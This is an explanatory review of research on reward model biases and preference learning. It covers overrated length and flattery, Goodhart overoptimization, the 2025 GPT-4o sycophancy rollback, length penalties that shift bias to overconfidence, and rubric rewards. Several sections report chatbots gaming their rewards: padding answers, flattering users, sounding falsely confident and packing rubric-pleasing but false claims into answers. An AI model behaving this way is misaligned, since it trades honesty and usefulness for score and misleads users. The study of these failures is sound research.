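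Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority's choice. They then tested four reward models and three AI systems often used as judges, all now outdated. On average, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, the rate was over 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for lists.

Some of this disagreement has causes other than bias. If 70% of people prefer the plain version of an answer, a majority vote of three people will pick the other version about 22% of the time, so even a perfect model would often seem wrong. People could also call a pair a tie, which the researchers' formula counts as a choice of the plain version, whereas a model almost never scores the two versions equally.

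The correlations are better evidence, because random errors by the judges weaken a correlation but don't usually reverse it. On average, having more of a feature correlated −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. When little else differed, people slightly disliked these features, while the reward model clearly favored them. If it had copied people like these, its correlation would have been negative too.

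The tastes of the people who labelled the training data can't explain why the reward models favoured length, flattery and vagueness more than the people in the experiment did. In the 2,500 training comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled, these features had about the same correlation with the winning answers as in the experiment. Much of the difference must therefore come from the learning, which turned a weak or mixed pattern into a clear preference. Jargon is a less clear case, because answers with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data.

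All four reward models were trained on the same collection, so the relative contribution of each cause could differ with other data. Some of the collection's labels also came from AI models, which may have had their own biases.

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and kept the winner. After they retrained the models on these pairs, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But the effect varied a lot between features.

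| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

Retraining worsened the results for lists and flattery because the reward models hadn't overrated them before. The models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers slightly less often. In the new training pairs, the answer with the added feature always lost, so the models learned to penalize the feature. That helps when a model overrates a feature, but otherwise it creates a new bias.

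### When a chatbot trains to raise the score

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A chatbot trained against a reward model can at first raise its score by giving better answers, because the reward model partly tracks quality. As those improvements run out, the chatbot can more easily raise its score through whatever the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates length, the chatbot may start to pad its answers, so the score keeps rising while quality falls.

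In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall. They couldn't ask people about every answer, so they let one large reward model stand in for the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores went on rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gain in the true score roughly followed this formula:

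gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers differ from the chatbot's normal answers, and the constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gain is largest when d = a ÷ 2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons both allowed more optimization before the gain began to fall. The "true" standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment shows what happens when one model imperfectly copies another, and the size of the effect could differ with human judges.

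An automatic judge can fail on new work even if nobody has trained against it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an AI judge whose scores for psychological depth in short stories had a correlation of .646 with people's ratings. Those stories were older, and many differed widely in quality. The researchers then gave the judge 60 pairs of newer stories, one in each pair by a reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem before answering) and the other by an ordinary model.

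The judge scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs. Seven human readers chose that story only 55% of the time, and they hardly agreed on which stories were better. The judge's engagement scores had a correlation of −.70 with average sentence length, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. That doesn't prove sentence length caused the scores, but a judge that had seemed fairly accurate on older stories had a strong preference that the readers didn't share.

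### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried too hard to please users, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

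Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the influence of the company's main reward signal. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings contained useful information. But people may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it praises them.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before the launch, but nobody had told them to look for flattery. OpenAI launched the update after users responded well to it in A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions. These tests were badly suited to catching flattery because they measured whether users liked the new version, and OpenAI had just trained it on whether users liked its answers.

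Thumbs-up ratings aren't pairwise comparisons, since the user sees only one answer. The case is still relevant because the same thing could happen with any reward based on people's immediate approval. The diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't easily check it.

### A habit that spreads

A habit of style can spread for longer than flattery, which is easy to notice once someone points it out. Zamaraeva and colleagues counted "rather than" in 4,744 research papers on language technology from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. Its frequency rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%.

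AI models probably caused much of this increase. The researchers had several models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, used the phrase about as rarely as papers from 2019 did. GPT-6-sol, a much newer model, used it in every paper, about twice per 1,000 words.

Reward models may have reinforced the habit. The researchers took 424 sentences containing the phrase and replaced the clause it introduced with one of the same length that made no contrast. Each of four reward models scored the original higher about 70% of the time. All four belong to one family, so other reward models might score the sentences differently.

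Two of the researchers also marked the uses that annoyed them, without knowing which paper each came from. They marked about one in ten of the 2026 uses. If each use independently has a 10% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with eight uses, the average for 2026, has a 57% chance of annoying them at least once. A rater who compares two short answers may see the phrase once and find it careful. The problem appears only when the phrase is repeated, which a single comparison can't show.

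Zamaraeva and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and one of their tests counts against a simple version of it. They examined Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, and found that it used the phrase no more often after preference training than before. If preference training is responsible, something about how companies train commercial models must matter too.

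### Correcting the score

The most direct remedy is to make the reward model less sensitive to style. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training comparison affected a reward model's results on RM-Bench, then reweighted the comparisons and retrained the model. RM-Bench pairs correct answers with wrong ones in different styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The table shows how often the reward model scored the correct answer higher.

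| Which answer has the longer or more formatted style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Neither | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The wrong one | 42.4% | 56.6% |

A reward model that ignored style would have the same accuracy in every row. Before the correction, this model was right less than half the time when style favoured the wrong answer. On the Bradley-Terry scale, its results are roughly what we would expect if correctness added 0.9 points to an answer's score and richer style added 1.1. After the correction, richer style added only about 0.4.

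However, the model didn't get better at recognizing correct answers. Its accuracy barely changed on pairs in the same style, fell 14.0 points in the top row, and rose 14.2 points in the bottom row. The researchers had also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, and on a different benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

Another remedy is to train on ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only on the surface. Moya and colleagues let each answer in a tie win half the time. If m is the gap between the two scores, the average loss for a tie is:

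loss = −½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tied pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 1.13 when they are 2 points apart, so training pushes the scores together. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs, ties train the model to ignore a feature without training it to treat the feature as bad. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so the researchers looked for ties where the model's scores were far apart.

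In one test, a small language model was trained to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's real value depended on factors such as price and star rating. Irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, tended to go with better hotels in training but with worse ones in the test. The model was right 74.6% of the time with 500 ties chosen at random, and 92.1% of the time with 500 ties chosen for their large gaps.

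The researchers knew which hotels were equally good because they had written the formula for a hotel's value. Nobody has such a formula for essays. Someone could remove the bold type from an essay and label the two versions equally good, but that label assumes bold type never makes an essay better.

### Moving the bias somewhere else

Researchers have worked on length bias more than any other. A simple correction is to subtract a penalty for every word, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can create a different problem. They trained a small chatbot with a reward model, subtracting up to 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, and repeated the training four times at each penalty level.

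| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot expressed | .80 | .84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | .72 | .65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | .56 | .41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the chatbot also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty had caused neither problem.

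Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift from one bias to another. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Once long answers were penalized, sounding sure was another way to score well. The rise in confidence is quite small, though, and the large fall in accuracy could have a simpler cause. By shortening answers, the penalty may have cut reasoning that the chatbot needed to get them right.

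The usual tests of a reward model can miss this kind of failure because they use a fixed set of answers, while training changes the answers the chatbot gives. Lamparth and colleagues prove that even if the testers know the real quality of every answer, such a test can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. The outcome also depends on the chatbot that will be trained against the corrected score, and the test contains no information about that chatbot.

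Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published works on correcting these biases. None reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Twelve found that the chatbot's answers improved overall but didn't report what happened to other likely biases. To check for other biases, Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different chatbots against the corrected score, or having them pick their highest-scoring answers, and then measuring the answers' length, confidence, flattery and accuracy.

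They also retested an existing correction for length. Across all the answers in one benchmark, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from .316 to .037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now gave shorter ones higher scores, and for three of those four this bias was stronger than the original one. The correlation within a question is the one that matters in training, because a chatbot chooses between possible answers to a single question.

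### A taste test that needs no taste

Tests of aesthetic judgment can have the same weakness as reward models. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot version of TasteBench, in which AI models pick the better of two designs or pieces of writing. The pilot had 250 pairs from four areas: visual art and design, branding, books and technology. Three human experts judged every pair, and all three agreed on 247.

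Wu and colleagues then tried rules that involve no judgment. Always choosing the first item matched the experts' answer 95.6% of the time, because whoever put the pairs together had usually placed the better item first. In books, branding and technology, it was always right. Another rule, based on words in the file names, was right 91.2% of the time.

Shuffling the order of the items within each pair fixes the first problem. In a subset of 107 pairs, the better item came first 91.6% of the time before shuffling and 49.5% afterwards. The researchers also shuffled the pairs before testing five AI models, so this flaw doesn't explain the models' results.

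All five models still got every pair right in books, branding and technology. The experts had also agreed on every one of these pairs, so the pairs were probably very easy, and a perfect score on them may not show good taste. A model that can tell a professional book cover from a botched one may not be able to tell which of two professional covers is better. Only the visual pairs separated the models, which scored between 84% and 91% on them.

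The experts' agreement didn't reveal any of this. Even if they judged every pair on its merits, a rule that ignored the items would still have scored well on the test. Likewise, if the better answer in a reward model's test is usually the longer one, a high score may show only that the model can measure length.

### When length or a list is part of quality

Length and lists are not always surface correlates, because they sometimes make the work better. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. An answer that covers three side effects of a drug is longer than one that covers two, and probably more useful. A reward model that gave no credit for length or lists would score some answers too low.

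The evidence on lists supports this reply. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment liked lists even when little else differed, and reward models agreed with them more about lists than about any other feature. Training the models to score lists lower reduced that agreement.

But good agreement doesn't show that the reward models had learned when a list is appropriate. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much. If people also chose the list close to 90% of the time, a rule that always chose it, even for a letter of condolence, would have disagreed with them only about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 15% for the reward models.

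Length is different because the extra words in these experiments were mostly padding. People can dislike padding without disliking long answers that have more content. A reward model may correctly learn that longer answers are usually better and still be wrong to score an answer higher for length alone.

Removing every link between a feature and the score is usually not the best correction, because the same feature can help one answer and spoil another, as Sibley said of the colours in a painting. A single bonus or penalty for the feature can't reflect that difference. A better test would include many requests where people want a list and many where they want ordinary prose, then check whether the reward model's preference changes with theirs.

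## How much of shared preference resists being written down?

Engineers could write a standard down as a rubric and reward answers that meet it, instead of learning the standard from comparisons. This would avoid some of the biases of reward models, but a rubric leaves out any quality that people value and nobody can state. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much of preference depends on such qualities.

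### Three models of one preference

The researchers collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, creative writing and humour. They used 317 million judgments that people had already made for their own reasons, rather than hiring anyone to compare the texts. These judgments were verdicts, such as a conference accepting a paper; experts' selections from a large pool, such as prizes; and a community's votes, including upvotes and citations. Each of the 42 tasks is to predict one kind of decision from the text.

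The researchers trained three models for a task. The first uses only the results of computer programs, such as whether code passes its tests. The second also uses a language model's scores of the text on written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud". The third, the full model, learns directly from the texts and the decisions. The articulability gap is how much better the full model predicts than the second.

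One task is to predict which stories on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum get many upvotes. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model scores a random story with many upvotes above a random story without them, so guessing gives .50.

| Model | AUC | Above guessing | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | .609 | .109 | 37% |
| Programs and written criteria | .665 | .165 | 57% |
| Full model | .792 | .292 | 100% |

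Spangher and colleagues measure shared preference by how far the full model performs above guessing. The gap of .792 − .665 = .127 is 43% of that amount.

### Did the search miss some criteria?

A gap could mean that nobody looked hard enough for criteria. The researchers used four automated methods to find them. In one, they showed a language model examples of winners and losers and asked what distinguished them. They also drew on 53,413 criteria from sources such as professional guidance and community rules. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from .607 to .665, and the curve was levelling off at about .668.

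They then estimated the value of the criteria they hadn't found, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see:

value of missing criteria ≤ G × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

G is the improvement the search has produced, and μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. If a search added .02 and 60% of the last proposals were new, the missing criteria could add at most .02 × .6 ÷ .4 = .03. The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first.

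For the stories, this limit was .009, which was too low. When the researchers added criteria found by other published methods, the AUC rose by .038, to .703. The improvement exceeded the limit on ten of the 13 tasks they checked this way. The average gap on the 13 tasks falls from 38% of shared preference to 21% with these extra criteria and an allowance for others still missing.

### Did the full model learn surface correlates?

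The full model could also do better by learning surface features that correlate with the decisions. To find these features, the researchers scrambled the words in texts and scored the results. A criterion that still predicts the decision must depend on something like length or vocabulary. They also checked whether each feature still predicted the decision among texts of similar length or topic, and asked a language model whether the feature concerned the work's quality or only its context. They then removed the suspect features from the data or subtracted their influence from the models' scores.

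For the stories, subtracting 70 features, such as the density of short paragraphs, lowered the full model's AUC from .792 to .737, still well above .665. The full model also kept a clear lead in predicting citations. But in ten of 13 tasks, it fell to the level of the written criteria or below. Spangher and colleagues consider those ten results uninformative, because the correction also removes real quality that correlates with a suspect feature, such as length. Their reply is fair, but it means only a few of the gaps have passed this test.

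Acceptance at the ICLR conference is one of the doubtful cases. The suspect features, which included grammatical slips and a link to code in the abstract, predicted acceptance better on their own (.690) than the written criteria did (.668). Reviewers may really prefer papers without grammatical slips, so someone has to decide whether that preference is part of the standard.

### Results by field and by type of decision

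The table shows what fraction of shared preference is captured by programs and written criteria, based on per-task results for the 28 tasks with a usable full model. It uses only the researchers' own criteria, so it probably understates how much people could write down.

| Field | Tasks | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 72% (changes accepted into a project) | 92% | 100% (solutions matching the official approach) |
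| Mathematics | 4 | 74% (votes on answers) | 91% | 95% (solutions matching the official approach) |
| Journalism | 4 | 68% (engagement with tweets) | 88% | 95% (place on the homepage) |
| Law and policy | 2 | 85% (changes to a proposed rule) | 86% | 88% (comments that got a response) |
| Humour | 5 | 68% (removals from five forums) | 85% | 96% (removals from a joke forum) |
| Creative writing | 5 | 27% (removals from four forums) | 66% | 100% (an annual list of best stories) |
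| Academic research | 3 | 58% (citations) | 61% | 64% (papers chosen for special presentation) |

The 27% is misleading because it comes from applying one set of criteria to four forums with different rules. On the forum about books, a separate model using programs and written criteria reached an AUC of .837, compared with .606 for the four together.

The median share is 91% for experts' selections, 86% for verdicts and 71% for community votes. The gap also tends to be larger when more people take part in a decision (correlation of .46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to a group and changes too often for anyone to write it down. But popularity could produce the same pattern, since voters can influence each other, as they did in the Music Lab experiment.

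Programs and written criteria together captured 85% of the shared preference for upvoted jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the strongest criteria were how shareable a joke is and how well it misdirects the listener before the reveal. Programs alone captured a median of only 30% across the humour tasks.

This result also shows that the study uses "written down" in a weak sense. A criterion such as "the joke is shareable" is easy to write, but applying it takes some sense of humour, which the language model acquired in training. Such a criterion is much like one of Polanyi's maxims.

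### Which model picks what people chose?

The gap matters in practice if it changes which work a model selects. Spangher and colleagues took groups of items, such as several answers to one question, from which people had chosen only some. They then had each model pick the best item in each group. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model more often picked an item that people had chosen.

The full model's lead was largest for citations, at 17 percentage points. When the two models picked different papers, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. The ratio was 2.1 for papers accepted at ICLR and 1.5 for upvoted stories.

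A small gap doesn't guarantee a small loss. On a mathematics forum, the gap was larger for votes than for accepted answers, but relying on written criteria lost only about 1 percentage point for votes, compared with 7 for accepted answers. The loss also depends on how close the candidates are, because a slightly worse score can easily change the winner when they are close.

### What is in the gap?

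Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out other explanations one at a time, and that method can't rule out an explanation nobody thought of. Noise in the decisions is unlikely to explain the gap. Peer review, for example, is very noisy, but no model can predict random noise in papers it hasn't seen.

Popularity is a better candidate, at least for citations. In one test, the researchers kept the second model's criteria the same and added how often the most similar papers in the training data had been winners. Its AUC rose from .627 to .746, which closed 46% of the gap. The win rate of similar papers predicted citations better by itself (.739) than all the criteria did. Much of this gap may therefore be knowledge of which topics attract citations, which someone could write down as a list, though the list would soon be out of date. Adding the same information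 did not improve predictions for jokes and closed only 12% of the gap for stories.

The language model may also apply the criteria badly. When five models scored the stories on the same 45 criteria, the AUC ranged from .619 to .660, and more capable models generally did better. The researchers estimate that an ideal judge would add at most .031 to the AUC, so judging errors could explain part of the gap for stories but not all of it.

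For each task, two people also read 50 texts that the full model had scored much higher than the written criteria did. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name, but adding criteria based on them closed little of the gap. Either the readers missed the qualities that mattered, or the language model couldn't identify a good twist when prompted to. Clear writing is also easy to process, so some of what the readers noticed could be fluency rather than quality.

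No expert wrote a rubric for the study. An expert helped put much of chick sexing into words, and a good editor might similarly find criteria that the automated search missed.

The percentages also depend on the full model, which is fairly small. For ICLR papers, half of the reviews predicted acceptance with an AUC of .881, while the full model, which read only abstracts, reached .777. The gap between the full model and the criteria would widen with a better model and narrow with better criteria.

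### Learning scientific taste from citations

Engineers can also train a judge on the many decisions people have already made, without writing any criteria. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, made 720,341 pairs of papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had clearly more citations. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The table gives the accuracy of their largest Qwen3 model, counting an answer as correct only if the model picked the same paper when the order was reversed.

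| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model, scored 81.6% on the first test. Training on computer science alone also helped in other fields, raising accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%.

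Tong and colleagues accept that citations are an imperfect signal of quality and that some important papers are recognized late. A paper may also collect citations because its topic is fashionable, and in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, reviewers' scores for accepted papers had almost no relation to later citations.

The researchers' best reply is that the model also got better at predicting reviewers' scores, which it was never trained on. But it got better at predicting online attention too, so it may have learned what makes a paper attract notice, which could affect all three measures. The authors' reputation and the broad topic can't be the whole explanation, because training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when the researchers matched papers on both.

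Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. Three other language models chose its ideas over those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from a judge not trained on citations, so learning from citations explains only part of the improvement. Nobody has carried out the ideas to see which were good.

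### One researcher's taste

A model of a community's taste may fit none of its members well. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model scored research proposals on six written criteria, including novelty, depth and generality. The system started with weights meant to represent the wider field, then adjusted them for each of seven quantum researchers using 15 comparisons. It could also add rules when a researcher's choices didn't fit any fixed set of weights.

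Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals. The system used the same criterion scores for both researchers, so it could represent their disagreement only as a difference in how they used the criteria. A rubric can therefore list the right criteria without determining what a particular person will prefer.

The personalized models scored .693 on new pairs, and the model of the wider field scored .680. A perfect score is 1, and pairs count for more if the researcher was confident. With ten test pairs per researcher, the difference amounts to about one pair out of 70. The experiment shows that tastes differ, but not that 15 comparisons are enough to learn them.

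### The case for rubrics as rewards

Rubrics can still be useful rewards even if they leave something out. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, usually from a reference answer. Another model then checked each answer against the criteria. In the simplest version, the reward is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

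Suppose a rubric has an essential criterion weighted 1, an important one weighted 0.7 and an optional one weighted 0.3. An answer that meets only the essential and optional criteria gets 1.3 out of a possible 2, or 0.65.

In another version, the grader weighs the criteria itself and gives one overall rating. This version did best overall. Compared with training on plain overall ratings, it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

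Another experiment on HealthBench compared sources of reward. For the three that used rubrics, the grader read the criteria and then gave an overall rating.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

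Giving the grader a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped most. HealthBench marks answers against rubrics, so it may favour models trained on rubrics, but the multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem. The experiments didn't include a reward model trained on people's comparisons, so they don't show that rubrics work better than learned preferences.

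### How models game a rubric

A model can raise its rubric score by exploiting the grader's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and used three stronger language models to check the grading.

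With the weak grader, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly awarded medical credits early in training and 65% later on. The grader often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited a point the answer never stated. With the strong grader, the checkers rejected 15–21%, and this share didn't grow.

A strong grader couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. The three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

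Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. People can easily list facts that an answer should include, but nobody can list every way in which it could be misleading or tedious. The model learned to write long answers that covered more points and contained more false claims.

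All the judges were language models, so people might have disagreed with them. But the usual bias towards long answers can't explain why the judges without a rubric preferred the original model, because its answers were shorter.

### Combining criteria and preferences

Some methods keep the rubric but make it harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Neither helps with a quality that nobody has thought to include in the rubric.

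Comparisons can help find such qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues point to methods that compare pairs of answers during training and use the differences to write new criteria. These methods can respond to bad habits that appear only after training has begun, which a fixed rubric may miss.

Engineers can also use different rewards for different kinds of questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that used automatic checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. Using both worked better than using either alone.

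A third option is to give a preference model the criterion scores along with the text, as Spangher and colleagues did for some versions of their full model. This raised the AUC for accepted answers on the programming site Stack Overflow from .743 to .764. It made no real difference for upvoted stories, and on seven of 26 tasks the combined model did worse than one trained on the text alone.

Spangher and colleagues' full model predicts people's choices better than written criteria do. But they didn't train a chatbot using any of their models as the reward, and a chatbot trained on the full model might still learn to give answers that the model scores too highly, as chatbots do with other reward models.
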